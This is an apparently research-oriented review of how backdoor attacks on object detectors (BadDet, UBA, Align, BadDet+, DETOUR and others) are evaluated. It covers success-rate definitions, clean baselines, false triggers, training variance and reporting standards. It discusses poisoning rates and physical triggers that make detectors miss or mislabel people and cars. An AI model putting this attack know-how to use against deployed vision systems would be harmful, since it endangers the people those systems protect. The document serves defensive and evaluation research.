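The Faster R-CNN comparison is safer. AnywhereDoor lowers that detector's score from 31.9 to 29.2, a relative loss of 8.5%. A user who expected 37.4 would find the score 22% lower and might well reject the model. The experiment shows that the attack adds little damage to a weak detector, but it doesn't establish whether the same holds for a good one, which has more clean performance to lose.

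### When a whole class can disappear from the average

On COCO, one of the Faster R-CNN detectors trained by Chan and colleagues has an AP of 58.4 for people on clean images. If it stopped detecting people altogether and nothing else changed, its mAP would fall by

58.4 ÷ 80 = 0.73 points

from 38.6 to about 37.9. That is less than the 0.9 points that BadDet+ costs the same kind of detector, which most readers would accept as preserved performance. The reverse calculation is just as awkward. AnywhereDoor's loss of 3.2 points on COCO adds up to 256 points of AP across the 80 classes. Every class may have lost a little, or the detector may have lost ten average classes completely.

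The thermal attacks by Yin and colleagues show that the damage can be uneven, because they report clean AP separately for people and cars. In one version, a single trigger turns every car within a set radius into a "person". The larger the radius, the more the clean images suffer:

| Radius | Change in AP for people | Change in AP for cars | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | −0.3 | −0.5 | 94.15% |
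| 150 pixels | −1.1 | −0.9 | 96.55% |
| 200 pixels | −6.9 | −3.4 | 96.38% |
| 250 pixels | −19.5 | −8.4 | 96.50% |
| 300 pixels | −31.8 | −16.4 | 98.19% |

The attack with the highest success rate lowers AP for the "person" class by 31.8 points, or 40% of its original 79.1, and AP for the "car" class by 16.4 points. The loss is probably larger for "person" because it is the target class. The trigger was always at the same point in these training images, so the detector may have learned to label cars in that part of the picture as people, with or without a trigger. On an 80-class dataset, the same losses in two classes would lower mAP by only 0.6 points.

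AP for the target class is therefore the most useful addition to clean mAP, followed by AP for the classes under attack. Target-class AP can't replace mAP, though. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, Chan and colleagues report a person AP of 58.4 after training for generation and 57.6 after training for global misclassification. That difference is 0.8, while overall mAP differs by 3.3, so most of the extra loss was in other classes. A table of all 80 APs can go in an appendix, and the main text can name the class whose AP fell most.

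### Objects hidden by the trigger itself

A sticker on a stop sign can make a detector miss the sign just by covering it, even if the detector has no backdoor. Chan and colleagues tested this by running clean detectors on triggered images, and the disappearance rate stayed below 5%. For sheep, the rate was 4.7% with clean detectors and 37.2% with backdoored ones.

These low figures apply to a 29-pixel chessboard trigger blended half-and-half with the image underneath. A solid patch of the same size would hide more of the image. The effect also depends on the detector. The white patch that Luo and colleagues put on every object lowers mAP by 6% on a clean Faster R-CNN and by 11% on a clean Sparse R-CNN. The patch's pattern matters little, since the clean Faster R-CNN's mAP stays between 34.7 and 35.2 with all four patterns they tried.

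This control matters most for large physical triggers. Zhao and colleagues use an umbrella held overhead, which can hide the head and shoulders from some angles, but they don't report running a clean detector on their videos. As a partial substitute, they test their backdoored YOLOv3 disappearance detector on frames where the umbrella is in the wrong position for the trigger. It missed the person 0%, 0% and 1.4% of the time in three videos filmed at 5.5 metres, so a nearby umbrella isn't enough to hide someone at that distance. The test doesn't cover their video of people up to 17 metres away, or show whether a clean detector would miss someone when the umbrella is in exactly the right position.

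### Subtracting the baseline

Let b be the success rate of a clean detector on the triggered images, under the same rules as the attack. If the backdoor acts on a share q of the remaining objects, then

ASR = b + (1 − b) × q

and therefore

q = (ASR − b) ÷ (1 − b)

For the sheep, this gives (37.2 − 4.7) ÷ (100 − 4.7), or 34.1%. The correction matters most when the attack is weak:

| Published ASR | Corrected, b = 5% | Corrected, b = 20% |
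|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 57.9% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 93.8% |

For disappearance, b counts the objects that the trigger covers and, unless the denominator already excludes them, the objects that the detector misses before any trigger is added. Both rates must use the same denominator.

The formula assumes that the backdoored detector, without its backdoor, would have failed as often as the clean one. That may be wrong, because poisoned training includes many objects with patches and could teach the detector to recognize objects despite a patch. One UBA detector in the traffic-sign tests by Dunnett and colleagues missed 0.00% of the signs with pasted triggers. If a clean detector missed 3%, the formula would give −3.1%, which can't be a share of objects. A negative result does show that the attack had no measurable effect or that the control doesn't match.

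Dunnett and colleagues don't list success rates for clean detectors, but their weakest attack gives a rough upper limit. On COCO with FCOS, UBA scores 28.65% for disappearance, and a clean detector would score no more than that unless UBA's training made the detector better at finding triggered objects. Even if the clean detector's rate, b, were 28.65%, correcting for it would only lower BadDet+ from 96.95% to 95.7%, so its result hardly depends on the missing control. Align could drop from 33.36% to 6.6%.

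### The blank row in DETOUR

Liu and colleagues include a clean detector in their main results table but leave its attack scores blank. Those scores could be high for untargeted generation, because an image counts as a success if it has even one stray box.

If false boxes fall on images at random, with an average of λ per image, then

Share of images with at least one = 1 − e^(−λ)

An average of 0.84 false boxes per image is enough for a score of 57%, and the failed attacks in the same table score about that much. The Blended baseline learned a trigger that covers the whole image, and it scores 56.77% with only a small patch in the corner and 56.96% with a larger one. BadNets, which learned a trigger in the corner, averages 58.25% over the whole image. A detector probably scores about 57% when the trigger does nothing, since two different backdoors are unlikely to have half-worked to the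 same degree.

The table shows what the correction would do if b were 57%:

| Attack, untargeted generation | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DETOUR, trigger in the corner | 99.74% | 99.4% |
| DETOUR, averaged over positions | 96.85% | 92.7% |
| SIG, full-size trigger | 81.57% | 57.1% |
| Blended, full-size trigger | 75.12% | 42.1% |
| BadNets, averaged over positions | 58.25% | 2.9% |

DETOUR still looks strong, and its lead over BadNets grows. But one value of b may not suit every row. DETOUR's detector for this goal has a clean mAP of 44.82, compared with 53.75 for the clean detector, and it may well produce more false boxes. To check this, the evaluator has to run the backdoored detector on clean images and apply the same success rule.

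### Success without the trigger

Applying the success rule to clean images also exposes detectors that have learned the attacker's label too broadly. Liu and colleagues trained DETR detectors with very faint triggers and found that the attack worked almost anywhere in the image. They suggest that the detectors couldn't pick out the trigger, so they learned to associate ordinary objects with "person". On clean images, these detectors labelled only 40% to 60% of objects correctly, compared with more than 90% for a clean detector. Many of the attack's successes would probably have happened without the trigger.

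A harder test uses something that resembles the trigger. Zhao and colleagues measured the false trigger rate with the umbrella out of position. For misclassification, the rate averaged 1.13% with YOLOv3 and 3.92% with YOLOv8. For disappearance, it averaged 0.47% with YOLOv3 and 1.62% with YOLOv8.

How often false triggers set off the backdoor depends heavily on how closely they resemble the real one. Yin and colleagues wanted their heated sign to trigger the backdoor only within a chosen temperature range. At first, signs outside the range set it off more than half the time. Adding correctly labeled training images of signs at the wrong temperature reduced the rate to between 5% and 22% in digital tests, and to between 6% and 9% with real signs. The worst results came from a range in the middle of the scale, where a sign can be either slightly too cool or slightly too warm.

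Someone who tested the original detector only on images without a sign would have found nothing wrong. A useful set of near misses would include the trigger in another colour, a plain patch of the same size, and everyday objects that look similar, which for a blue square on a road sign might be a parking permit or a blue sticker. The test should also run a clean detector on the same images, because some apparent false triggers will be ordinary errors.

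A high false trigger rate makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident and gives the attacker less control over when the detector fails. How much these effects matter depends on the attacker.

### Variation between training runs

Two detectors trained on the same data from different random starting points get slightly different scores, so a published drop of 1 point could come from the backdoor or from random variation between training runs. Dunnett and colleagues give single figures without a spread in their main tables. They repeated their tests of defences ten times, but those repeats vary the clean images used to repair a backdoored detector, so they don't show how much scores vary between backdoor training runs.

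Their test of trigger colours gives a rough idea of how much clean mAP varies between training runs. They trained five BadDet+ detectors for each attack goal and design, each with a different trigger colour. Clean images contain no trigger, so its colour should make little difference to clean mAP. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with four trigger patterns.

| Detectors | Clean mAP | Standard deviation |
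|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ disappearance, FCOS, traffic signs, five triggers | 54.82 to 57.82 | 1.3 |
| BadDet+ disappearance, DINO, traffic signs, five triggers | 51.55 to 54.83 | 1.5 |
| UBA, Faster R-CNN, COCO, four triggers | 36.8 to 36.9 | 0.05 |

On traffic signs, two single runs could easily differ by 3 points even if the methods are equally good. On COCO, the four runs are almost identical, so UBA's loss of half a point from 37.4 may well be real, although that baseline comes from only one clean run. These estimates of run-to-run variation could be too high if the trigger's appearance affects clean mAP, as Dunnett and colleagues suspect for a multi-coloured trigger on DINO. The COCO estimate could be too low if all four runs used the same random seed.

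The usual remedy is to train several detectors of each kind and compare the averages. With n clean and n backdoored detectors, and a standard deviation of s for both, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly

2 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

With s at 1.3 and five runs of each, the margin is about 1.6 points, or slightly more with the usual small-sample correction. Reducing it to 1 point takes 14 runs of each, which few researchers could manage on a large dataset. With s at 0.05, two or three runs are plenty. A pilot with a few clean runs would show which case applies.

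An attacker can train several detectors and keep only the best, so the best run matters for judging the threat. The reported attack success and clean mAP must both come from that run, because combining the highest success rate from one run with the highest clean mAP from another would describe a detector that nobody has trained.

### Margins of error that keep images together

Even with a fixed detector, the score depends on which images happened to be in the test. Attacks on objects in the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so they need the same correction as frames from one video clip.

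Suppose a test has 500 images with eight attacked objects each, and the attack succeeds on 80% of the 4,000 objects. Treating every object as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points. If results within an image have a correlation of 0.3, the 4,000 objects give only as much information as 4,000 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 1,290, independent objects, and the margin grows to ±2.2 points.

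As with video clips, resampling whole images avoids having to estimate the correlation. The evaluator keeps all the attacked objects in each image drawn and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When a test makes a separate copy of the image for each object, as in the tests by Dunnett and colleagues, all the copies of one photograph have to stay together because they show the same scene. For example, eight copies of a street scene might differ only in which car carries the trigger.

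To compare a clean and a backdoored detector, the evaluator should score both on the same images in each draw and record the difference. A hard image usually lowers both scores, so the difference varies less than either score alone. The same draws can give a margin of error for the corrected success rate, as long as the evaluator recomputes b in each one. mAP isn't an average over images, so the script has to rank all the predictions again in each draw.

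These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. In the traffic-sign tests, a detector could have a 1-point margin on its clean mAP and still score 3 points differently if trained again.

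## Why published results are hard to compare, and what to report

Even with good controls and an accurate margin of error, two papers' success rates are comparable only if both papers counted successes in the same way, and they rarely did. The table gives the protocols behind nine sets of published results.

| Work | Attack goals | Unit | Denominator | IoU cut-off | Confidence threshold | Trigger in the test images | Clean metric |
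|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (BadDet) | generation, regional and global misclassification, disappearance | object, or trigger for generation | boxes of the attacked classes in the clean test set, or triggers | 0.5 | 0.5 | corner of each object, corner of the image (global) or a random point (generation) | mAP at 0.5 |
| Luo and colleagues (UBA) | disappearance | none, scored by mAP | none | several, through mAP | none needed | centre of every object | mAP from 0.5 to 0.95 |
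| Cheng and colleagues (Align) | disappearance, generation | trigger | triggers on large objects already found, or on empty background | 0.5 for finding the object first, not stated for its disappearance | not stated | centre of the object, or background | mAP from 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Shin (mask-based) | disappearance, misclassification, generation | trigger | triggers inserted | 0.5 | 0.5 | faint change across an object's box or a random region | mAP at 0.5 |
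| Yin and colleagues (thermal) | disappearance and misclassification of cars | car | triggered cars found on the clean image | no value in the main text | not in the main text | block on each car, one trigger near several cars, or a heated sign | AP for people and cars, IoU not in the main text |
| Lu and colleagues (AnywhereDoor) | removal, misclassification, generation | object, or image for generation | boxes predicted on the clean image, or images | 0.5, unused for generation | 0.3 | small tile repeated across the whole image | mAP from 0.5 to 0.95 |
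| Zhao and colleagues (CIS-BA) | misclassification, disappearance | video frame | frames that meet the trigger condition | not stated | not stated | real umbrella held overhead | mAP at 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Dunnett and colleagues (BadDet+) | regional misclassification, disappearance | object | eligible objects, one per copy of the image | 0.5 | not stated | centre of the object on COCO, several positions on traffic signs | mAP from 0.5 to 0.95 |
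| Liu and colleagues (DETOUR) | misclassification, disappearance and generation, each with and without a target class | image in the formulas, object in the main text | images | symbol without a value | not stated | corner of the image, or a grid of positions | mAP at 0.5, at 0.75 and from 0.5 to 0.95 |

Eight of the nine papers report a success rate, but only Chan, Shin and Lu and their colleagues give both the IoU cut-off and the confidence threshold used to calculate it.

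Entries that look alike can differ. Shin uses "VOC" to mean the 2007 test set, while Lu and colleagues use it to mean the 2007 validation set, which has 2,510 images. Lu and colleagues also feed COCO images to their detectors at 500 by 300 pixels, which may explain part of their low clean mAP. Image size affects any rule written in pixels. Under the BadDet+ size rule, an object 40 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image is just large enough for a trigger, but shrinking the image to 500 pixels reduces the object to 31 pixels, which is too small.

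The closest match in the table is between BadDet (Chan and colleagues) and Shin's mask-based attack. Both used a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG-16 feature extractor, trained it on the combined VOC data for disappearance, and set both cut-offs at 0.5. BadDet reports 67.3% and Shin reports 98.3%, but Shin's attacker controls the whole training process, while BadDet's only poisons the data. The denominators may also differ. If BadDet divided by all labelled people and its detector found 80% of them when the trigger was absent, the attack suppressed 84% of the people it could have, and the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 14.

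Shin's denominator needs interpretation. The paper divides by the number of triggers inserted, but an attack succeeds only if the detector found the object before the trigger was added. If every object got a trigger, the success rate couldn't exceed the detector's recall. The 99.87% for YOLOv5 would then require the detector to find at least 99.87% of the objects at a score above 0.5, which is hard to believe with a clean mAP of 90.66. Shin probably inserted triggers only on objects the detector had found, or left the others out of the count.

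### BadDet at 62.8% and at 99.48%

Chan and colleagues report that regional misclassification succeeds on 62.8% of objects with Faster R-CNN on COCO. Dunnett and colleagues retrained the attack on the same dataset, with a detector of the same name, and got 99.48%. Both papers count a success when the detector puts a target-class box on the object, and neither requires the true label to go, so the basic rule isn't the cause. These things did change:

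| | Original | Retrained | Likely effect on the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects tested | all sizes | shortest side of at least 40 pixels | raises it |
| Confidence threshold | 0.5 | not stated | raises it if the threshold is lower |
| Triggers per test image | one on every eligible object | one | unclear |
| Detector | VGG-16 version | PyTorch's default pipeline | probably raises it |
| Trigger | half-transparent chessboard, 29 pixels, in the corner | blue square, 4 to 24 pixels, in the centre | probably small |
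| Poisoned objects per poisoned training image | every object outside the target class | one | lowers it, if anything |
| Target class | "person" | not named | probably small |

The judgements about the trigger and the target class are based on experiments that Chan and colleagues ran on VOC2007. Replacing the chessboard trigger with a picture of a watermelon made almost no difference, and neither did placing the trigger at random positions. A trigger of only 5 by 5 pixels still worked fairly well. Changing the target class from "person" to "sheep" lowered the success rate only from 88.2% to 85.2%.

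The amount of poisoned data also cannot easily explain the rise. Dunnett and colleagues say they kept the original poisoning rates, which are shares of images, but they poisoned one object per image, so the retrained detector did better with fewer poisoned examples.

The most likely causes are the choice of objects, the confidence threshold and the detector. The size rule could explain much of the difference. If the original attack failed on every object the rule excludes, and worked as often on the rest as it does on VOC2007, the rule would have to exclude about 29% of the objects to raise the score from 62.8% to 88.2%. Anyone with the COCO labels can count how many it does exclude. The other 11 points would need another cause, most likely a better detector or a lower threshold.

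The papers don't show how much of the difference in scores comes from the detector and its training, and how much comes from the rules. Two detectors and two sets of rules give four possible scores, but only two have been reported. The easiest way to get a third is to run the retrained detector on COCO objects of all sizes with a threshold of 0.5. A score near 99% would suggest that the difference comes mainly from the detector and its training, while a score near 63% would suggest that it comes mainly from the rules.

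### Align, from over 92% to 32%

The abstract of the Align paper gives a success rate of more than 92% with 5% of the training images poisoned. Dunnett and colleagues measured between 32% and 62% for the same attack. The two results are for different detectors, so the gap does not show that the replication failed.

The 92% comes from a series of tests in which Cheng and colleagues varied one setting at a time. They don't name the detector there, but at a 10% poisoning rate the success rate and clean mAP are identical to their main results for YOLOv3. Dunnett and colleagues didn't test Align on YOLOv3. These are the disappearance rates on COCO for the detectors that allow a closer comparison:

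| Detector | Tested by | Training images poisoned | Trigger size in the test | Disappearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Cheng and colleagues | 5% | fixed | 92.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Cheng and colleagues | 100% | fixed | 77.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Dunnett and colleagues | original default | fixed | 61.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | Dunnett and colleagues | original default | scaled to the object | 38.23% |
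| DETR | Cheng and colleagues | 100% | fixed | 50.7% |
| DINO | Dunnett and colleagues | original default | fixed | 50.66% |
| DINO | Dunnett and colleagues | original default | scaled to the object | 32.15% |

The attack success rate drops 54 points, from 92.6% to 38.23%. Almost 16 of those points are the difference between YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in the original paper, even though the Faster R-CNN detector had far more poisoned data. Another 24 come from scaling the trigger on the same detector, so they reflect a real weakness of the attack. The remaining 15 are the difference between two Faster R-CNN detectors tested with fixed triggers.

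The two papers counted different objects, which makes the 15-point gap harder to explain. Cheng and colleagues tested only objects that were much larger than the trigger and that the detector had already found. Dunnett and colleagues put the fixed-size trigger on objects of any size, so it sometimes hides much of a small one, and they don't report excluding objects that the detector missed before the trigger was added. Both differences should raise Dunnett and colleagues' score, yet it is the lower one. If they counted those misses as successes and recall was 80%, the trigger suppressed only about 52% of the objects that the detector would have found, and the unexplained gap grows to 25 points.

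The cause could be the confidence threshold, which neither paper states, or the training. "Original default" is also ambiguous, because Cheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images for their main YOLO results and all of them for Faster R-CNN and DETR. The poisoning rate can greatly affect attack success. In their tests on what appears to be YOLOv3, success fell from 92.6% with 5% of the images poisoned to 43.9% with 1%.

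When the trigger is fixed, the two papers' results on transformer-based detectors agree almost exactly. That may be a coincidence, since DINO is a later and more accurate relative of DETR. The trigger covering the objects explains little of the original scores, because only 1.6% to 6.6% of the objects disappeared when Cheng and colleagues ran clean detectors on their triggered images.

### Other attacks that share a name

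Two papers in the protocol table include a baseline called "BadNets", but the baselines are very different. Lu and colleagues trained one detector to learn a separate trigger for each of hundreds of attack targets, and they report a 9.7% success rate for targeted misclassification. Liu and colleagues trained for one goal at a time, and they report an average success rate of 94.37% over six goals with the trigger in the corner.

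Reimplementations can disagree even when the metric is the same. For BadDet's global misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN, Chan and colleagues report a poisoned mAP of 16.9 on COCO and 57.3 on VOC2007, at IoU 0.5. Zhang and colleagues, who used BadDet as a baseline for their scene-wide attacks, got 34.0 and 49.4. The original attack therefore appears much stronger on COCO but weaker on VOC2007. Part of the COCO difference comes from the models' scores before the attack is triggered. The later paper's clean Faster R-CNN scores 58.1, while the original paper's backdoored model scores only 35.3 on clean images. As shares of those scores, the poisoned results are much closer, at 59% and 48%.

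### When the inventor of an attack also writes the test

Dunnett and colleagues introduced the BadDet+ attack in the same paper as the evaluation protocol under which it ranks first. The attack's training penalises exactly the labels that the protocol's true detection rate counts. The rate is still a good measure, because an attacker who needs the true label to disappear has to know whether it did, but the older attack was not designed to do well on it.

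The attacks are also compared under different conditions. A BadDet+ attacker can change the training loss, whereas BadDet, UBA and Align only poison the data. Dunnett and colleagues set the weight of their penalty separately for YOLO, to balance attack success against clean mAP, and don't say whether they used separate images to choose it. In the main tables, they kept the other attacks at their default poisoning rates. They tried many other rates in an appendix, but none let UBA match BadDet+ without a heavy loss of clean mAP.

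Some of the paper's criticisms of earlier work are too harsh. It says that all existing attacks test only one fixed trigger position, but Chan and colleagues also tested random positions. It also says that BadDet measures disappearance by mAP, although BadDet reports a success rate as well. These small errors don't change the results, but they are a reason to check the original papers before repeating a criticism.

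The paper reports some results in which BadDet beats BadDet+, which suggests that the protocol wasn't designed only to make BadDet+ win. BadDet does better on traffic signs with YOLOv5, and its misclassification attacks generally survive further training on clean images better.

Dunnett and colleagues are not unusual in this. Liu and colleagues introduced the average over trigger positions and trained their own attack, DETOUR, with triggers at many positions. DETOUR beats BadNets by 71 points on that average but ties with it in the ordinary corner test. The most convincing ranking would come from a team with no attack of its own in the comparison.

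### The three-object scene under the published rules

Keeping the detector's output fixed and changing only the scoring rules removes the effect of differences in training. The table below does this for the invented scene with person A, car B and dog C. It assumes that all three objects are large enough to test, that the boxes on the clean image match the true boxes, and that the detector would give the same output with every paper's trigger placement. Where a paper gives no confidence threshold, the table uses 0.5, with the result at 0.3 in brackets if it differs.

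| Rule | Disappearance | Misclassification as "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1 of 1 person, 100% | 1 of 2 objects, 50% |
| Luo and colleagues | no rate, mAP at IoU 0.5 falls from 66.7 to 50.0 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1 of 2 found objects, 50% (0%) | – |
| Shin, counting only found objects | 1 of 2, 50% | 1 of 1, 100% |
| Yin and colleagues | 0 of 1 car, 0% | 1 of 1 car, 100% |
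| Lu and colleagues, untargeted | 0 of 2 boxes, 0% | 0 of 2 boxes, 0% (any wrong class) |
| Lu and colleagues, targeted | 0 of 1 person, 0% | 1 of 1 car, 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, treating the scene as one frame | person missed, 100% (0%) | – |
| Dunnett and colleagues | 2 of 3 objects, 67% (33%) | 1 of 2 objects, 50%, with a TDR of 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, untargeted disappearance and targeted misclassification | 0 of 1 image, 0% | 1 of 1 image, 100% |

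Both columns run from 0% to 100% for the same detector output.

In the two rows for Lu and colleagues, the scene scores 100% for turning a car into a "person" but 0% for giving it any wrong label, which is normally easier. This happens because only their printed untargeted algorithm requires the old label to disappear. Under the wording in their text, the untargeted score would arguably be 50%, since car B gains a box of another class. The scene also counts as a successful generation attack under their rules, because the number of boxes above 0.3 rises from two to three, even though the detector did not report a nonexistent object.

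The 67% for Dunnett and colleagues includes dog C, because their definition depends only on whether the detector reports the object's original class. If they exclude objects the detector had already missed, the score is 50%, the same as for Cheng and colleagues.

### Towards a common protocol

The Armory toolkit partly standardises scoring by providing software that anyone can run to compute metrics for the four BadDet goals. Its users therefore make the same scoring choices, but scores based on its definition of disappearance may not match the original BadDet scores.

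The BadDet+ protocol goes further in its choice of tests but doesn't cover object generation attacks or global misclassification attacks. Without a stated confidence threshold, a second team could follow every written step and still get different numbers.

A shared scoring program would help most if authors also released their detectors' raw output. For each test image, this output would include every predicted box with its class and score, down to a low score such as 0.01, along with the true boxes and the position and size of each trigger. It would cover both the clean and the backdoored detector, each run on images with and without triggers. Other researchers could then apply any of the matching rules, thresholds and denominators above in a few minutes without retraining anything. They would still need the detectors to test other trigger sizes or positions.

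### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a score, and what can go wrong without it.

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Attack goal, attacked classes and target class | comparing an attack that hides only people with one that hides anything |
| Detector version, input size, dataset split and training schedule | crediting an attack with the effect of a different detector |
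| Share of images and number of objects poisoned, and whether the attacker controls training | ranking attackers with different powers as if they were equals |
| Which objects get a trigger, with the minimum size and how many were excluded | leaving out the small objects on which the attack fails |
| Trigger size, position, number per image, and whether it is pasted or photographed | mistaking success at the trained size and position for success anywhere |
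| Unit and denominator, with raw counts | counting objects that the detector had already missed, or mixing images with objects |
| Reference box, IoU cut-off and whether the class must match | counting a relabelled car as vanished in one paper and as detected in another |
| Confidence threshold, how it was chosen, and a curve of success against it | presenting small drops in score as disappearances |
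| For misclassification, the success rate, the TDR and the replacement rate | calling an object relabelled when it has two labels |
| The same success rule applied to a clean detector, and to images without the trigger | blaming the backdoor for ordinary errors |
| Clean mAP of both detectors at a stated IoU, with AP for the target and attacked classes | hiding the loss of a whole class, or starting from a weak detector |
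| Number of training runs, and margins that keep each image or clip together | mistaking luck for a difference between attacks |

A few sentences can cover most of this, as in this invented example for a disappearance attack: "At a confidence threshold of 0.35, chosen on separate clean images, and an IoU cut-off of 0.5, the detector no longer reported 412 of the 530 cars it had found without the trigger (77.7%). A clean detector lost 11 of 518 (2.1%)." The raw counts let a reader change the denominator. If the test set had 700 labelled cars, the reader could work out that the trigger suppressed 59% of them.

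The abstract should also state which detector and setting its main result comes from. In the Align paper's abstract, "more than 92% on YOLOv3" would have been much less confusing.

### Reading a paper that leaves items out

1. **Trace the main figure to its row in a table.** Note the detector, the dataset and the poisoning rate, and check whether the other detectors in the paper do much worse.
2. **Look for the missing settings outside the main text.** Lu and colleagues give their threshold in the supplementary material, for example. If the code is public, check the scoring script. A software default is a reasonable guess when there is no script, but it remains a guess.
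3. **Work out the score under each plausible denominator.** For a disappearance rate R and a clean recall r, the share of found objects that the trigger suppressed is 1 − (1 − R) ÷ r, R or R ÷ r, depending on whether earlier misses counted as successes, were left out or counted as failures. With R at 67.3% and r at 80%, the three results are 59%, 67% and 84%. A result below 0% or above 100% means that the reading is wrong or that the guess for recall is.
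4. **Ask which way a missing threshold could have moved the score.** A high one usually flatters disappearance, and a low one usually flatters misclassification and generation. The size of the effect can't be worked out without the boxes.
5. **Compare rows within the paper before comparing papers.** Two attacks scored by the same team on the same detector share most of the unstated choices, so their order is usually more reliable than either figure.
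6. **Check whether the conclusion survives every reading that remains.** If one attack beats another only under some of them, the honest answer is that the published figures don't show which is stronger.
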